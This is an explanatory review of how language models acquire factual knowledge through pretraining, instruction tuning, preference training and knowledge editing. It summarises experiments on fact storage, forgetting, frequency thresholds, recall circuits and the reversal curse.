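# Where knowledge enters a language model: pretraining, instruction tuning, human feedback and structured injection compared

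## What counts as knowledge in a language model, and the four ways it is trained

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the network's weights, which are numbers that then stay fixed while the model answers. Most current models have billions of them. Without a search engine or a supplied document, a model can draw facts only from its weights, and researchers call the knowledge stored there parametric knowledge.

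Developers train a language model in stages, first on raw text, then on example answers, and then on judgements about which of two answers is better. Some also add facts from a database, or rewrite a single fact inside a finished model. It is hard to determine how much each of these contributes to what a model knows, partly because "knows" has several meanings, and experiments show that a model can know something in one sense but not in another.

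A correct answer alone does not show how a chatbot became able to give it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), which separates kinds of factual error, uses the example of asking which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A chatbot that correctly answers "Oasis" may have learned the fact in pretraining, the first stage, since it is on the public web. But after that stage the model might still have failed to produce the fact when asked in this direction, from club to band, and become able to do so only through later training or by writing out some reasoning before it answered.

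### The usual order of training

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a complete training pipeline, with the data and saved weights (checkpoints) from every stage. Pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token of a very large body of text, ran for up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The model was then trained on a further 100 billion tokens of selected material rich in mathematics, code and question answering, and then on long documents. The result is the base model, and all later training is called post-training. Olmo 3 was post-trained on example answers, then on preferences between answers, and then with reinforcement learning, in which the model earns rewards for its answers, many of them from automatic checks.

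Pretraining takes far more time and computation than the later stages. Training and evaluating the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took roughly 56 days, about 47 of which went to the base model. The gap is wider in the older figures for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model trained on human feedback. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) reports that pretraining used 3,640 units of computation, training on example answers used 4.9, and training on human feedback used 60. This is a reason to expect a model to learn most facts during pretraining, though computation is only a rough proxy for facts learned.

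The training stages usually come in this order, but they don't have to. Apertus 1.5, a fully open Swiss model, puts reinforcement learning before preference training (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *Apertus 1.5*). The boundary between base training and post-training isn't clean either. Olmo 3's developers deliberately mixed instructions and worked reasoning into the last part of base training, so a base model may already have seen thousands of example answers. What a model learned before post-training therefore didn't necessarily come from raw text.

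### The four routes

Pretraining needs no human labels because the next token in the text serves as the correct answer. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the one that actually came next. This rewards learning whatever makes text predictable, including grammar, tone and many facts. It does not reward truth itself, so training reinforces a popular error as much as a correct statement. It does not reward helpfulness either. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, notes that base models treat instructions "as text to complete rather than commands to execute".

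Instruction tuning is a form of supervised fine-tuning that uses prompts paired with example answers. The model is again trained to predict text token by token, but the target is now the example answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, describes fine-tuning GPT-3 on demonstrations by hired labelers. The model is trained to imitate the example answer in the same way whether it could already have given that answer or the answer contains a fact it has never seen.

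Human-feedback alignment trains a model on comparisons between answers instead of on example answers. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict these rankings, and reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the reward model and adjusts the weights using pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Both methods favour answers the judge prefers, so correctness counts only as far as the judge notices it and cares about it. RLHF is also limited as a way of teaching facts because the model trains on its own answers, and a fact that never appears in them cannot be rewarded. DPO can use answers written elsewhere, which loosens that limit.

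Structured knowledge injection starts with explicit facts, most often written as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). Developers can turn triples into sentences and train on them, or feed them to the network by other means. They can also calculate a change to particular weights. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) describes an edit of this kind that made a model place the Space Needle in Paris. The signal rewards producing the chosen object for the given subject and relation, and careful methods add a penalty for changing anything else. Developers alone choose the facts, and they can insert a falsehood as easily as a truth. Injection has no fixed place in the order of training, and the listed training stages of Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5 do not include it.

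### Knowing a fact and remembering a sentence

A model that can recite "Paris is the capital of France" may have stored a fact about France or only a string of six words. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes knowledge, which is information abstracted from the form in which it appeared in training, from memorisation, which stays tied to particular training text. The working test for knowledge is whether the model can produce the fact in wordings that did not appear in training.

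That test is difficult to run on a commercial model, since outsiders rarely have its training text. Zucchet and colleagues avoided this problem by using short biographies of invented people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, including a birthplace, a university and an employer, which were inserted into sentence templates. For each person, the researchers kept some templates out of training to use in the test. They also calculated how well a model could do if it had learned only how common each answer was. A model that beats this baseline on unseen sentences must have learned something about particular people. It cannot have inferred the answers, because no attribute follows from another.

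Calderon and colleagues use a stricter test for real models and real facts. They wrote four questions per fact, two asking for the object and two reversed to ask for the subject, and sampled eight answers to each. They count a fact as known only if more than half of the model's gradable answers to each question are correct. The invented biographies always name the person before the attribute, so a model could pass the first test perfectly and fail this one. Whether a fact counts as known always depends on the range of wordings tested, so comparing two results requires checking which range each one used.

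The distinction between remembering sentences and knowing facts also matters in practice. The developers of the first Apertus models suppressed verbatim memorisation during training, which would make little sense if the two were the same ability.

### Storing, accessing and overwriting

One of the invented people, James Frida Zhu, works for Global Dynamics. Before training on the biographies, a model can only guess Zhu's employer. If it can afterwards correctly complete a sentence about Zhu's job that it wasn't trained on, the training has stored a new fact.

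The Boardwalk question shows that a model can have a fact in its weights but access it through only some forms of a question. A model may correctly say that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk, yet fail to name the band when asked which band played its first gig there. To measure storage separately, Calderon and colleagues gave models the original Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the answer, and asked them either to continue it or to answer a question about it. A fact counts as stored if the model succeeds on either task, but as known only if it answers all four of the ordinary questions correctly. They chose facts that could not be inferred from the passage, so that a good guess would not be counted as stored knowledge.

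GPT-5 and Gemini 3, frontier models from 2025, had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the 2,150 facts tested, but could not recall 25 to 33 per cent without written reasoning. When models reasoned first, they recalled 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. Reasoning doesn't change a model's weights, so this gain is strong evidence that the facts were already stored. All the facts came from Wikipedia, which is given extra weight in pretraining, so the models have probably stored a smaller share of more obscure facts.

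Overwriting changes a fact the model has already stored. After Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, to place the physicist Pierre Curie in medicine, it described him as the inventor of the first vaccine. Overwriting can also happen by accident, which matters more for ordinary training. Zucchet and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on facts about new people quickly corrupted what they had stored about people they had already learned about.

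Factual forgetting is the usual name for the loss of answers a model once gave correctly. It can come from damage to the stored association or from a failure to retrieve it. One way to tell which is to give the model the start of the original passage. If the model can still complete the passage, the fact is still stored.

Much of the argument about post-training concerns this difference. The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that knowledge comes almost entirely from pretraining and that later stages mainly bring it out. On this view, the chatbot's "Oasis" was already in the base model. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, distinguishes what a model represents internally from how it turns that into an answer (the readout), and finds that post-training mostly changes the readout. Post-training improved answers about whether negated statements are true but, on average, worsened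 judgements of whether a human or an AI wrote a German text. The authorship test is only indirect evidence about factual knowledge, because the prompt contains everything needed for that judgement.

### How a stored fact comes out

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each token is represented by a list of numbers, and two components in each layer add to those numbers. The attention component brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward component works on each token position alone. The standard account of factual recall gives the two components different jobs. Much of that account comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), which used prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the right next word is "Apple".

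1. Early attention layers gather the tokens of the name at its last token, so that "Beats" and "Music" become one subject.
2. Feed-forward layers look up attributes of that subject and add them at the same position. Many arrive at once, whether or not the prompt needs them.
3. Attention carries the relation, here "is owned by", to the final position of the prompt.
4. Later attention layers use the relation to pick the matching attribute out of the subject's representation, and the model outputs "Apple".

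The evidence comes from disabling parts of the model. In GPT-2, cancelling the early feed-forward layers at the end of the subject's name removed about 88 per cent of the subject-related words that Geva and colleagues could read from its representation, while cancelling attention there removed less than 30 per cent. Before the last step, the correct attribute ranked around thousandth among the candidate tokens at the subject position, so that step is a real selection. Meng and colleagues had already reached a similar view of the lookup through causal tracing, which garbles the subject's name and restores one internal state at a time. They placed the lookup in the middle layers, whereas Geva and colleagues stress the lower ones.

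The outline also holds for newer models. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduces the tracing result on Google's Gemma-2-2B. A related pattern appears in a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), restoring the first attention layer gave a recovery score of 0.24, restoring the next eight feed-forward layers gave 0.78, and restoring both gave 0.94. Post-training also seems to change little about where knowledge is stored, since *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) found nearly the same storage locations before and after it.

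The division of labour has not held up so well. Attention layers performed the final extraction in only 68 per cent of the GPT-2 cases, and in about a third of those an attention head stored the link between subject and attribute in its own weights, so attention stores some facts too. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews later work that found several mechanisms whose contributions add up to the answer.

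Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, go further and call the view that facts sit in specific feed-forward layers "simplistic and misleading". They searched Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B for the smallest set of layers that must process a name before the model can answer. Most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them, and for about four facts in five, a different, deeper set also worked. It is unknown whether the models use these alternative sets without experimental intervention. The finding is still evidence against the idea that training stores each fact in one place.

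These findings come mostly from tests of simple one-step facts, each with one subject, one relation and a one-word answer, using only prompts that the model already got right. Meng and colleagues did not test logical, spatial or numerical knowledge. Even for these simple facts, an edit worked in only one direction. Changing a model's output about the Space Needle did not change its output about Seattle's iconic landmark.

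## How pretraining builds up a fact, step by step

### One sentence and the probability of its key words

A fact rarely enters a language model all at once. Pretraining works through trillions of tokens in small steps, and each step changes the weights slightly to reduce a quantity called the next-token loss. Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, give it in its usual form. For a text made of the tokens x₁, x₂ and so on,

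loss = −Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁; θ)

where θ stands for the weights and P is the probability the model gives to each token after all the tokens before it. Training lowers the average of this sum over the whole body of text.

"James Frida Zhu currently works for Global Dynamics" is a sentence in the style of Zucchet and colleagues' invented biographies. Most of its tokens carry no fact about Zhu, and any model that has learned English can predict "for" after "works". Knowledge of Zhu only helps to predict the employer's name. The biographies draw on 500 employers, so a model without that knowledge can do no better than give each a probability of 1/500. Its loss on the name is about 6.2, the natural logarithm of 500. A model that gives "Global Dynamics" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1.

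A training step on this sentence makes "Global Dynamics" more probable after these words. Because the model uses the same weights for every other text, the step has to be small, and later steps on unrelated text can undo some of it. One step usually isn't enough to produce a reliable answer. If the probability rises from 0.002 to 0.02, the log probability goes up by 2.3, but a sampled answer will still be wrong 98 times in 100. Researchers who study how models learn facts therefore often track log probabilities, which change long before the answers do.

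### What remains of a single exposure

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) were the first to measure this process closely, in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They used OLMo, a predecessor of Olmo 3, because its developers had published intermediate weights, the optimiser state and the exact order of the training data. This let them resume pretraining partway through, with a few inserted passages as the only change. They did this with models of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, resuming each after roughly 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens.

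The researchers had GPT-4 write 120 passages about things that don't exist, such as a government of Mars led by a prime minister called Zorgon. Each passage had 15 probes, for a total of 1,800. Each probe was a sentence with its ending removed, and the researchers measured the log probability the model gave the missing words. For each passage, five probes repeated a sentence exactly, five paraphrased one, and five required the model to combine several sentences.

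The passages went into training on three schedules, with 40 passages on each:

- **Repeated:** the identical passage ten times, once every 100 training steps.
- **Paraphrased:** ten versions of the passage in different words, at the same intervals.
- **Once:** a single insertion at the start.

Each training step covered about 4 million tokens, nearly all of them ordinary pretraining text. After the 1,000-step insertion schedule, training continued for another 1,500 steps without the passages.

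On all three schedules, the log probability of the missing words jumped after an insertion, then fell as ordinary text followed. If the next insertion came soon enough, the next jump started from a higher level. Chang and colleagues call these jumps "micro-acquisitions" and conclude that a model learns a fact by accumulating them faster than it loses them. The jumps were largest for exact sentences, smaller for paraphrases and smallest for the probes that combined sentences.

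Chang and colleagues defined two measures. The first, which they call effectivity, is the immediate gain in log probability, measured from just before an insertion to the highest point in the next 50 steps. The window is needed because the optimiser carries part of each update into later steps, which delays the peak. The gain was larger in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the smaller one. It was no larger after 1.5 trillion tokens than after 170 billion, so long pretraining had not made the model any quicker at picking up a new fact. They suggest that more data helps instead because more facts then recur often enough to accumulate.

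The other measure, retainability, is the share of the gain that survives t steps after the last peak:

R(t) = [ℓ(peak + t) − ℓ(before)] / [ℓ(peak) − ℓ(before)]

Here ℓ is the log probability of the missing words, and "before" means before the model's first exposure to the passage. R is 1 at the peak and 0 when the whole gain has gone. Plotted against the logarithm of time, R fell in nearly a straight line:

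R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a · log₁₀(t₂ / t₁)

The paper calls this a power law, though the formula describes a logarithmic decline. For the 7-billion-parameter model, *a* lay between 0.14 and 0.26, depending on the checkpoint, the schedule and the type of probe, so the model lost roughly a seventh to a quarter of the original gain with every tenfold increase in time. The loss slows over time, and is about as large between step 10 and step 100 as between step 100 and step 1,000.

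Forgetting tended to be faster after identical repetition than after paraphrases, and it was also faster with small batches. When the researchers cut the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128, each insertion produced a larger jump, but they estimated that the gain would disappear dozens of times sooner, measured in training tokens.

### A fact that comes up too rarely

The fitted line gives an estimate of how long a gain lasts. For the 7-billion-parameter model at 500 billion tokens, with the paraphrased schedule and paraphrased probes, *a* was 0.23 and the line reached zero after about 87 billion tokens.

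Suppose a model is pretrained on 5.9 trillion tokens, as Olmo 3 was, and the data mentions Zhu's employer 20 times at even intervals, or once every 295 billion tokens. Suppose each mention raises the log probability of the correct answer, "Global Dynamics", by 0.5, a figure chosen only for illustration. The first mention raises the probability from 0.002 to about 0.0033, but it falls back to 0.002 long before the next mention. The probability is therefore no higher after the twentieth mention than after the first. If nothing were lost between mentions, 12 would be enough to raise it to about 0.8.

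With 200 mentions, the gap shrinks to about 30 billion tokens, and by the fitted line roughly a tenth of the gain would remain at the next mention. That mention can then add to what is left, although the model may still never learn the fact. Chang and colleagues use the term "learnability threshold" for the longest gap at which gains can still accumulate.

Their numbers for this threshold are rough. They followed forgetting for about 1,500 steps, or 6 billion tokens, so a zero point at 87 billion tokens is more than ten times beyond the range they observed. They warn that the real threshold may differ from their estimate and probably varies with the type of fact. They also measured only probabilities, not when a model began to produce the right answer.

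Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) later tested the effect of the gap between examples in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They trained OLMo models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters from scratch and added small invented tasks to the training text, such as comparing tokens by an arbitrary order. In one experiment they kept the task's overall frequency constant and changed only its spacing, from one example in every batch to 100 examples in every hundredth batch. The models learned the task less well when the gaps were wide.

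Between insertions, small models lost most of what they had gained, while larger ones kept enough to build on. Huang and colleagues propose that a large model has room to learn the common material almost completely, so common text then produces only weak updates that no longer overwrite the rare material. Measurements inside the models support this. In a 20-million-parameter model, updates from ordinary text often pointed along the direction that mattered for the task, whereas in a 1-billion-parameter model they were almost unrelated to it. The tasks involved a structure to discover rather than isolated facts, so the result supports the mechanism but does not establish a threshold for facts.

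### Three phases in a model that starts from nothing

Chang and colleagues began with models that had already trained on at least 168 billion tokens. Zucchet and colleagues studied an earlier stage by training small models from scratch only on their invented biographies. Their standard model had 44 million parameters and trained for 16,000 steps on the biographies of 64,000 people.

Learning went through three phases. In the first, very short phase, the model learned which values each attribute can take. For example, it learned that an employer is one of 500 companies, but not which company employs which person. Its loss then matched that of an ideal model with no knowledge of individuals, which is the 6.2 calculated above for employers. The loss hardly changed in the second phase, then fell again in the third as the model began to connect people with their attributes.

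The middle plateau lengthened almost linearly as the number of people rose from 4,000 to 256,000. Each person comes up half as often when the population doubles, so the result fits a statistical explanation, in which a model must be trained on several biographies of the same person before it can detect that attributes belong to individuals. The three phases also appeared with different learning rates, batch sizes and model sizes, and in a recurrent network without attention.

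Although performance does not improve during the plateau, the model's internals are changing. Zucchet and colleagues showed this with a method they call attention patching. They trained a reference model and saved copies of it at different times. They then trained a new model from the same initial weights, but replaced its attention patterns with those of a saved copy. Attention patterns determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. The new model had to learn everything else from scratch. It learned faster with patterns from later in the plateau, and with patterns from after the plateau it had no plateau.

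Patterns saved after only 500 or 1,000 steps were an exception, as they were worse than untrained ones. At that stage, when predicting an employer, the model attended mostly to the words that show an employer is coming and little to the name. This was enough to guess a typical employer, but it hindered learning where a particular person works. Attention to the name then increased throughout the plateau.

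The proposed explanation for why attention matters so much is that it determines where the error signal goes during training. Suppose the model predicts the wrong employer for Zhu. To store the right one, training has to change what the feed-forward layers add at Zhu's name. The error signal reaches that position through attention, so if attention is spread over irrelevant words, little of the correction arrives where the fact should be stored. Once the attention route exists, the model learns much more from each biography. The patching experiment is good evidence that attention patterns cause the delay, but the evidence on which circuit forms is weaker because it comes from watching the patterns change.

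### Some people more often than others

In these first experiments every person appeared equally often, unlike in real text. Zucchet and colleagues also tried uneven populations, in which the i-th person appears with probability proportional to 1/i^α. When α is 0 everyone is equally frequent, and when α is 1 a few people dominate, much as a few words dominate ordinary language. The plateau was shortest when α was between 0.6 and 0.8. A few frequent people give the model enough repetition to build its recall circuit, which then works for everyone else.

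Uneven data also has a drawback. After the plateau, how well a model recalls facts about the whole population depends mostly on the people who appear least often in its training data, and an uneven distribution makes those people even rarer. The best distribution therefore depends on how much of training the plateau takes up. Large populations and short training runs favour more uneven data.

Changing the distribution during training avoids part of this trade-off. The researchers trained first on a small group and then on everyone. With 128,000 people, the best version of this schedule reached about 95 per cent accuracy. To check that the gain didn't come only from concentrating training on fewer people, they trained another model on 83,000 people throughout. It learned nearly all of them, which is only 63 per cent of the full population. The researchers tuned the schedule on one artificial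 task, so it isn't a ready-made method for training commercial models, but it shows that a frequent fact can speed up the learning of unrelated rare ones.

### Why confident errors appear together with knowledge

Zucchet and colleagues also tested their models on 16,000 people who never appeared in training. The ideal response to an unknown name is to spread the probability over all employers, which gives the no-knowledge loss of 6.2. The models came close to this loss during the plateau. Shortly afterwards, as they began to learn about the people in the training data, their loss on the unknown people rose above 6.2. They had started to give unknown people specific employers and birthplaces, which put too much probability on wrong answers.

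The timing makes sense given how recall works. Before the plateau ends, the name has little influence on the answer, so an unknown name does no harm. Afterwards the model uses the name to look up the answer, even when the name is unfamiliar. Nothing in the training data discourages this, because unknown people never appear there. Zucchet and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that the feed-forward layers may behave like a table that matches names only approximately. A new name would then bring up something stored under similar names, and confusion would grow as the table filled. They did find that the models were less confident about unknown people than about known ones, so low confidence gives some warning of an invented answer.

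A model can also make confident errors about rare facts that its training text contains. Liu and colleagues imagine a corpus that mentions one brand's red shoes a thousand times as often as another brand's blue shoes. A model can reduce its loss a good deal by learning that shoes are red and ignoring the brand. In Zucchet's terms, it is still in the first phase, where the answer depends on the type of attribute and not on the subject. When 500 employers are equally common, this shortcut spreads the model's guesses evenly among them, but when one answer dominates, the model gives that answer confidently even for subjects where it is wrong.

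Their evidence for this account is indirect. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities that vary widely in popularity, the base model Qwen3-4B answered 13 per cent correctly. When the researchers checked several of the model's likely answers, the correct one was among them for 32 per cent of the questions. This shows that the model often gives the correct answer some probability but ranks a wrong one higher, though it doesn't show that more frequent facts are the cause.

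### Steady accumulation or a plateau?

Chang and colleagues describe gains that begin with the first exposure, whereas Zucchet and colleagues describe a long period in which the model seems to learn nothing. The simplest explanation is that they studied different stages of training. A model trained on 170 billion tokens of varied text has probably already developed the circuits for recalling facts, so each new exposure can add directly to what it stores.

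One result from Chang and colleagues supports this. At the earliest checkpoint of their 1-billion-parameter model, log probabilities fluctuated so much that the forgetting curve fitted poorly for most types of probe. The model's later checkpoints did not have this problem, nor did any of the larger model's three checkpoints. They infer that a model may need a certain amount of pretraining before it can acquire facts stably, and that small models may need more. This resembles the end of a plateau, though they did not look at attention.

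Findings on whether models learn new facts more easily as training continues are harder to reconcile. When Zucchet and colleagues trained a model on one group of people after another, it learned later groups more easily, at least until the learning rate had fallen too far. Chang and colleagues found no such improvement between 170 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. These results can both be true if most of the improvement comes early, but neither experiment covers the whole course of training. Zucchet and colleagues consider their findings consistent with Chang's, though they saw more severe forgetting, which they attributed to more abrupt changes in their training data.

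The shape of a learning curve also depends on what it measures. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) reports that models learn rare tokens substantially later than common ones, so a smooth average can contain many separate, late advances. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that models become able to recognise a fact and to recall it at different times, in the same order across several model families, so there may be no single moment at which a model learns a fact.

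It is less clear how far results from small models apply to large ones. Zucchet and colleagues tested only models with between 44 million and 400 million parameters, and found that the length of the plateau depended more on the data than on model size. But they trained those models only on biographies. In real pretraining, facts about people compete with everything else on the web, and model size makes a large difference there.

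### Frequency thresholds

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies with web text and trained models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They found sharp thresholds in recall. A 410-million-parameter model recalled almost none of the facts in 1.28 million biographies when the biographies made up 30 per cent of the training text, but about 80 per cent of the facts when they made up 40 per cent.

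Longer training did not remove the threshold. When biographies made up 20 per cent of the text, a 70-million-parameter model still recalled almost nothing from them after training on 512 billion tokens, in which each person appeared about 3,000 times.

Gu and colleagues explain this as a problem of limited storage. Every bit of capacity that a model spends on biographies is unavailable for learning about web text. An ideal learner would use its capacity wherever it lowers the loss most, and a fact that comes up rarely lowers it very little. Below some frequency the best choice is to store none of the biographies, even if the model could hold all of them. The theory predicts that this frequency falls as the model grows:

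threshold frequency ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

where M is the model's capacity and α describes how fast the loss on web text falls as capacity grows (it is unrelated to the α of the uneven populations). The predicted exponent was 1.28 and the measured one 1.15. By the measured value, a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare.

Oddly, removing biographies from the training data can improve recall, which supports the explanation. The researchers removed half of the 1.28 million biographies but kept the share of biography text the same, so each remaining person came up twice as often. The 410-million-parameter model's recall rose from near zero to 37 per cent. When they kept 62.5 per cent of the biographies, recall was again near zero.

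A more recent experiment seems at first to show the opposite. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) put biographies of 20,000 people into a billion tokens of web text, with each person appearing between 1 and 256 times. Their model, which had about 42 million parameters, rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer, but its recall rose from 20 to 80 per cent between about 10 and 100 exposures. It seems strange that 100 exposures were enough here when 3,000 did not help a slightly larger model.

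The difference disappears if one measures exposures per token instead of total exposures. A hundred exposures in a billion tokens is one every 10 million tokens, and three thousand in 512 billion is one every 170 million. The number of times a model must encounter a fact therefore means little without the length of the training run.

Gu's frequency threshold can also be roughly compared with Chang's forgetting curve. Gu's 70-million-parameter model began to learn biographies when each appeared about once every 110 million tokens. If the measured exponent holds, a model 100 times as large could learn them at gaps about 200 times as long, or a little over 20 billion tokens. The curve for Chang's 7-billion-parameter model reached zero at 87 billion tokens. The two estimates come from very different methods but agree to within a factor of about four. Both involve long extrapolations, so some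 of the agreement may be luck, but it suggests that forgetting between exposures and competition for capacity could be two descriptions of the same limit.

There is some evidence of the same pattern in models trained on real facts. Gu and colleagues tested the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 base models on PopQA, using Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for how often a fact appears in training text. Within each family, larger models could generally answer questions about less popular subjects. Calderon and colleagues found very high storage of Wikipedia facts in GPT-5 and Gemini 3, as one would expect if this trend continues.

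### Exposures that don't count, and exceptions to the rule

Even an exact count of how often a fact appears can mislead, because a model may treat two statements of the same fact as unrelated. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, inserted 2,048 invented facts into bilingual pretraining, with 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 exposures in each language. When a 360-million-parameter model trained on English and Arabic was questioned in one language, an exposure in the other was worth on average 0.9 per cent of an exposure in the language of the question. At 7 billion parameters, the figure was 5.9 per cent.

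This separation does not require differences in grammar or script. Gaber and colleagues made a second copy of English that was identical except that every token had a different number, and found no transfer between the copies. A fact that is common in English may therefore still be effectively rare in Arabic. They also found that accuracy within a language rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, with no sharp threshold. However, they used multiple-choice questions, which a model can get right with much weaker knowledge than it needs to produce the answer itself.

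Natural facts follow a less regular pattern than invented ones. *LMEnt* (2025) traces facts through a pretraining corpus and reports that models forgot some with more than a thousand mentions and learned some with ten or fewer. It suggests that when a fact first appears and how the text names its subject may also matter. Its standard is lenient, since it counts a fact as learned if the model answers any one question about it correctly. The result makes a single frequency threshold for all facts unlikely, but it doesn't rule out thresholds altogether.

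When developers continue pretraining on new documents, what a model learns about an entity still depends on how often the entity appeared in its original training. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), models learned little or nothing about entities that had been rare in that training. Their knowledge of frequent entities improved for a short time and then got worse. One way to counter forgetting is to adjust the number of exposures during training. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeatedly measured a model's knowledge of an invented fact and changed the amount of inserted text to keep the measurement near a target. The final model learned the fact, although the measurements during training were very noisy.

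Developers can miss such failures because they usually judge a pretraining run by its average loss on text held back from training, and rare facts contribute almost nothing to that average. In the continued-pretraining experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the same documents 100 times. Its loss on the text kept falling before it levelled off, while factual recall peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed.

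Lu and Zhang found a subtler case in the number formats that developers use to make training cheaper. They compared a standard 16-bit format with a simulated 4-bit one. On web text the final losses differed by only about 2 per cent, but the 4-bit model needed about 1.5 times as many exposures to reach the same recall. Noise accounts for part of this difference. When they added random errors of the same size to the updates of a 16-bit model, its loss barely changed, but it also needed more exposures to each fact.

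## Why the wording and variety of pretraining text matter

Whether a model can use a fact depends both on how often the fact appears in the training text and on how the text presents it.

### Recited perfectly, but out of reach of a question

In the best-known demonstration, *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people and trained small GPT-2-style models on them from scratch. Each biography gave, in six sentences, the person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and the city of the employer's headquarters. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half, whose biographies were also in the pretraining data.

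In the basic version, each person had one biography, with its six sentences always in the same order. The models memorised these texts almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each attribute correctly more than 99 per cent of the time, but they answered only 9.7 per cent of the test questions correctly. They did best on birth dates (33 per cent), which always came first after the name. A larger model with 682 million parameters also failed after 1,350 passes over the biographies. A lighter fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights in place helped only slightly, so forgetting during fine-tuning doesn't explain the result.

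Accuracy rose to 96.6 per cent when each person had five biographies that differed in both wording and sentence order. It was 41 per cent when only the wording varied and 70 per cent when only the order did. One biography per person, with its sentences in a random order, gave only 4.4 per cent, so the benefit came from training on several arrangements of the same person's biography.

Question-answer pairs could make up for a lack of variety if they were included in pretraining. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half the people into pretraining, while still giving each person only one biography. The models then answered 86.6 per cent of the questions about everyone else, compared with 9.7 per cent when the same kind of questions were added only after pretraining. Adding the questions later was enough, however, when the models had read five varied biographies per person. The mixed training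 was unlike ordinary pretraining because 80 per cent of its entries were questions and answers, whereas the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange supplied about 2 per cent of the training tokens for Meta's first Llama model.

### What the model attaches a fact to

Allen-Zhu and Li trace the failure to the text that precedes each attribute. In a fixed-order biography, the employer comes after the name, birth date, birth city, university and field of study. The model can reduce its loss by linking the employer to this whole combination rather than directly to the name. A question about the employer includes only the name, so the model doesn't recall the fact.

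They tested this with probes, small classifiers trained to read an attribute from the model's internal state at a given point in the text. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, a probe placed early in the text identified the employer about 2 per cent of the time, close to guessing. Accuracy reached almost 100 per cent only at the token just before the employer. When the model had been trained on five varied biographies per person, accuracy was almost 100 per cent before the model had read any attribute. A second kind of probe used only the person's name, and its accuracy closely tracked the model's accuracy in answering questions. This fits the standard account of recall, in which the model looks up attributes at the end of the subject's name.

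A model can also transfer this way of storing facts from one group of people to another. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each, left the text about the original people unchanged, and fine-tuned only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4 to 86.8 per cent. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect. The result helps explain why models trained on the web can answer questions about people who are mentioned there in only one form. Zucchet and colleagues similarly found that including people who appear often in the training text speeds up learning about those who appear rarely.

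### Facts that run in one direction

Paraphrasing a fact doesn't teach a model to recall it in both directions if every version puts the name and description in the same order. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". They wrote 30 paraphrases of each fact, all in the same order. Given new prompts containing the description, the largest GPT-3 model produced the right name 96.7 per cent of the time if the training text had put the description first, but never if it had put the name first. After name-first training, the right name was no more probable than a random one, and adding facts about other people in both orders didn't help.

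GPT-4 showed a similar asymmetry with real facts. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time. It could easily reverse a statement given in the prompt, so it was able to make the inference. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reached the same conclusion in controlled experiments and found that training on both orders largely removed the problem. A fair test needs a reversal that follows from the original fact. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two halves of "A is B" doesn't always produce one.

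The likely cause is next-token prediction. In the sentence about Hawthorne, training rewards the model for predicting the title from the name, but never the name from the title. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested this with training that hides some words and makes the model fill them in. On facts about invented celebrities, Google's Gemma-3 4B scored close to zero on reversed questions after ordinary training and 45 per cent after training with hidden words. When training never hid the name that the reversed question asked for, the score fell to zero again.

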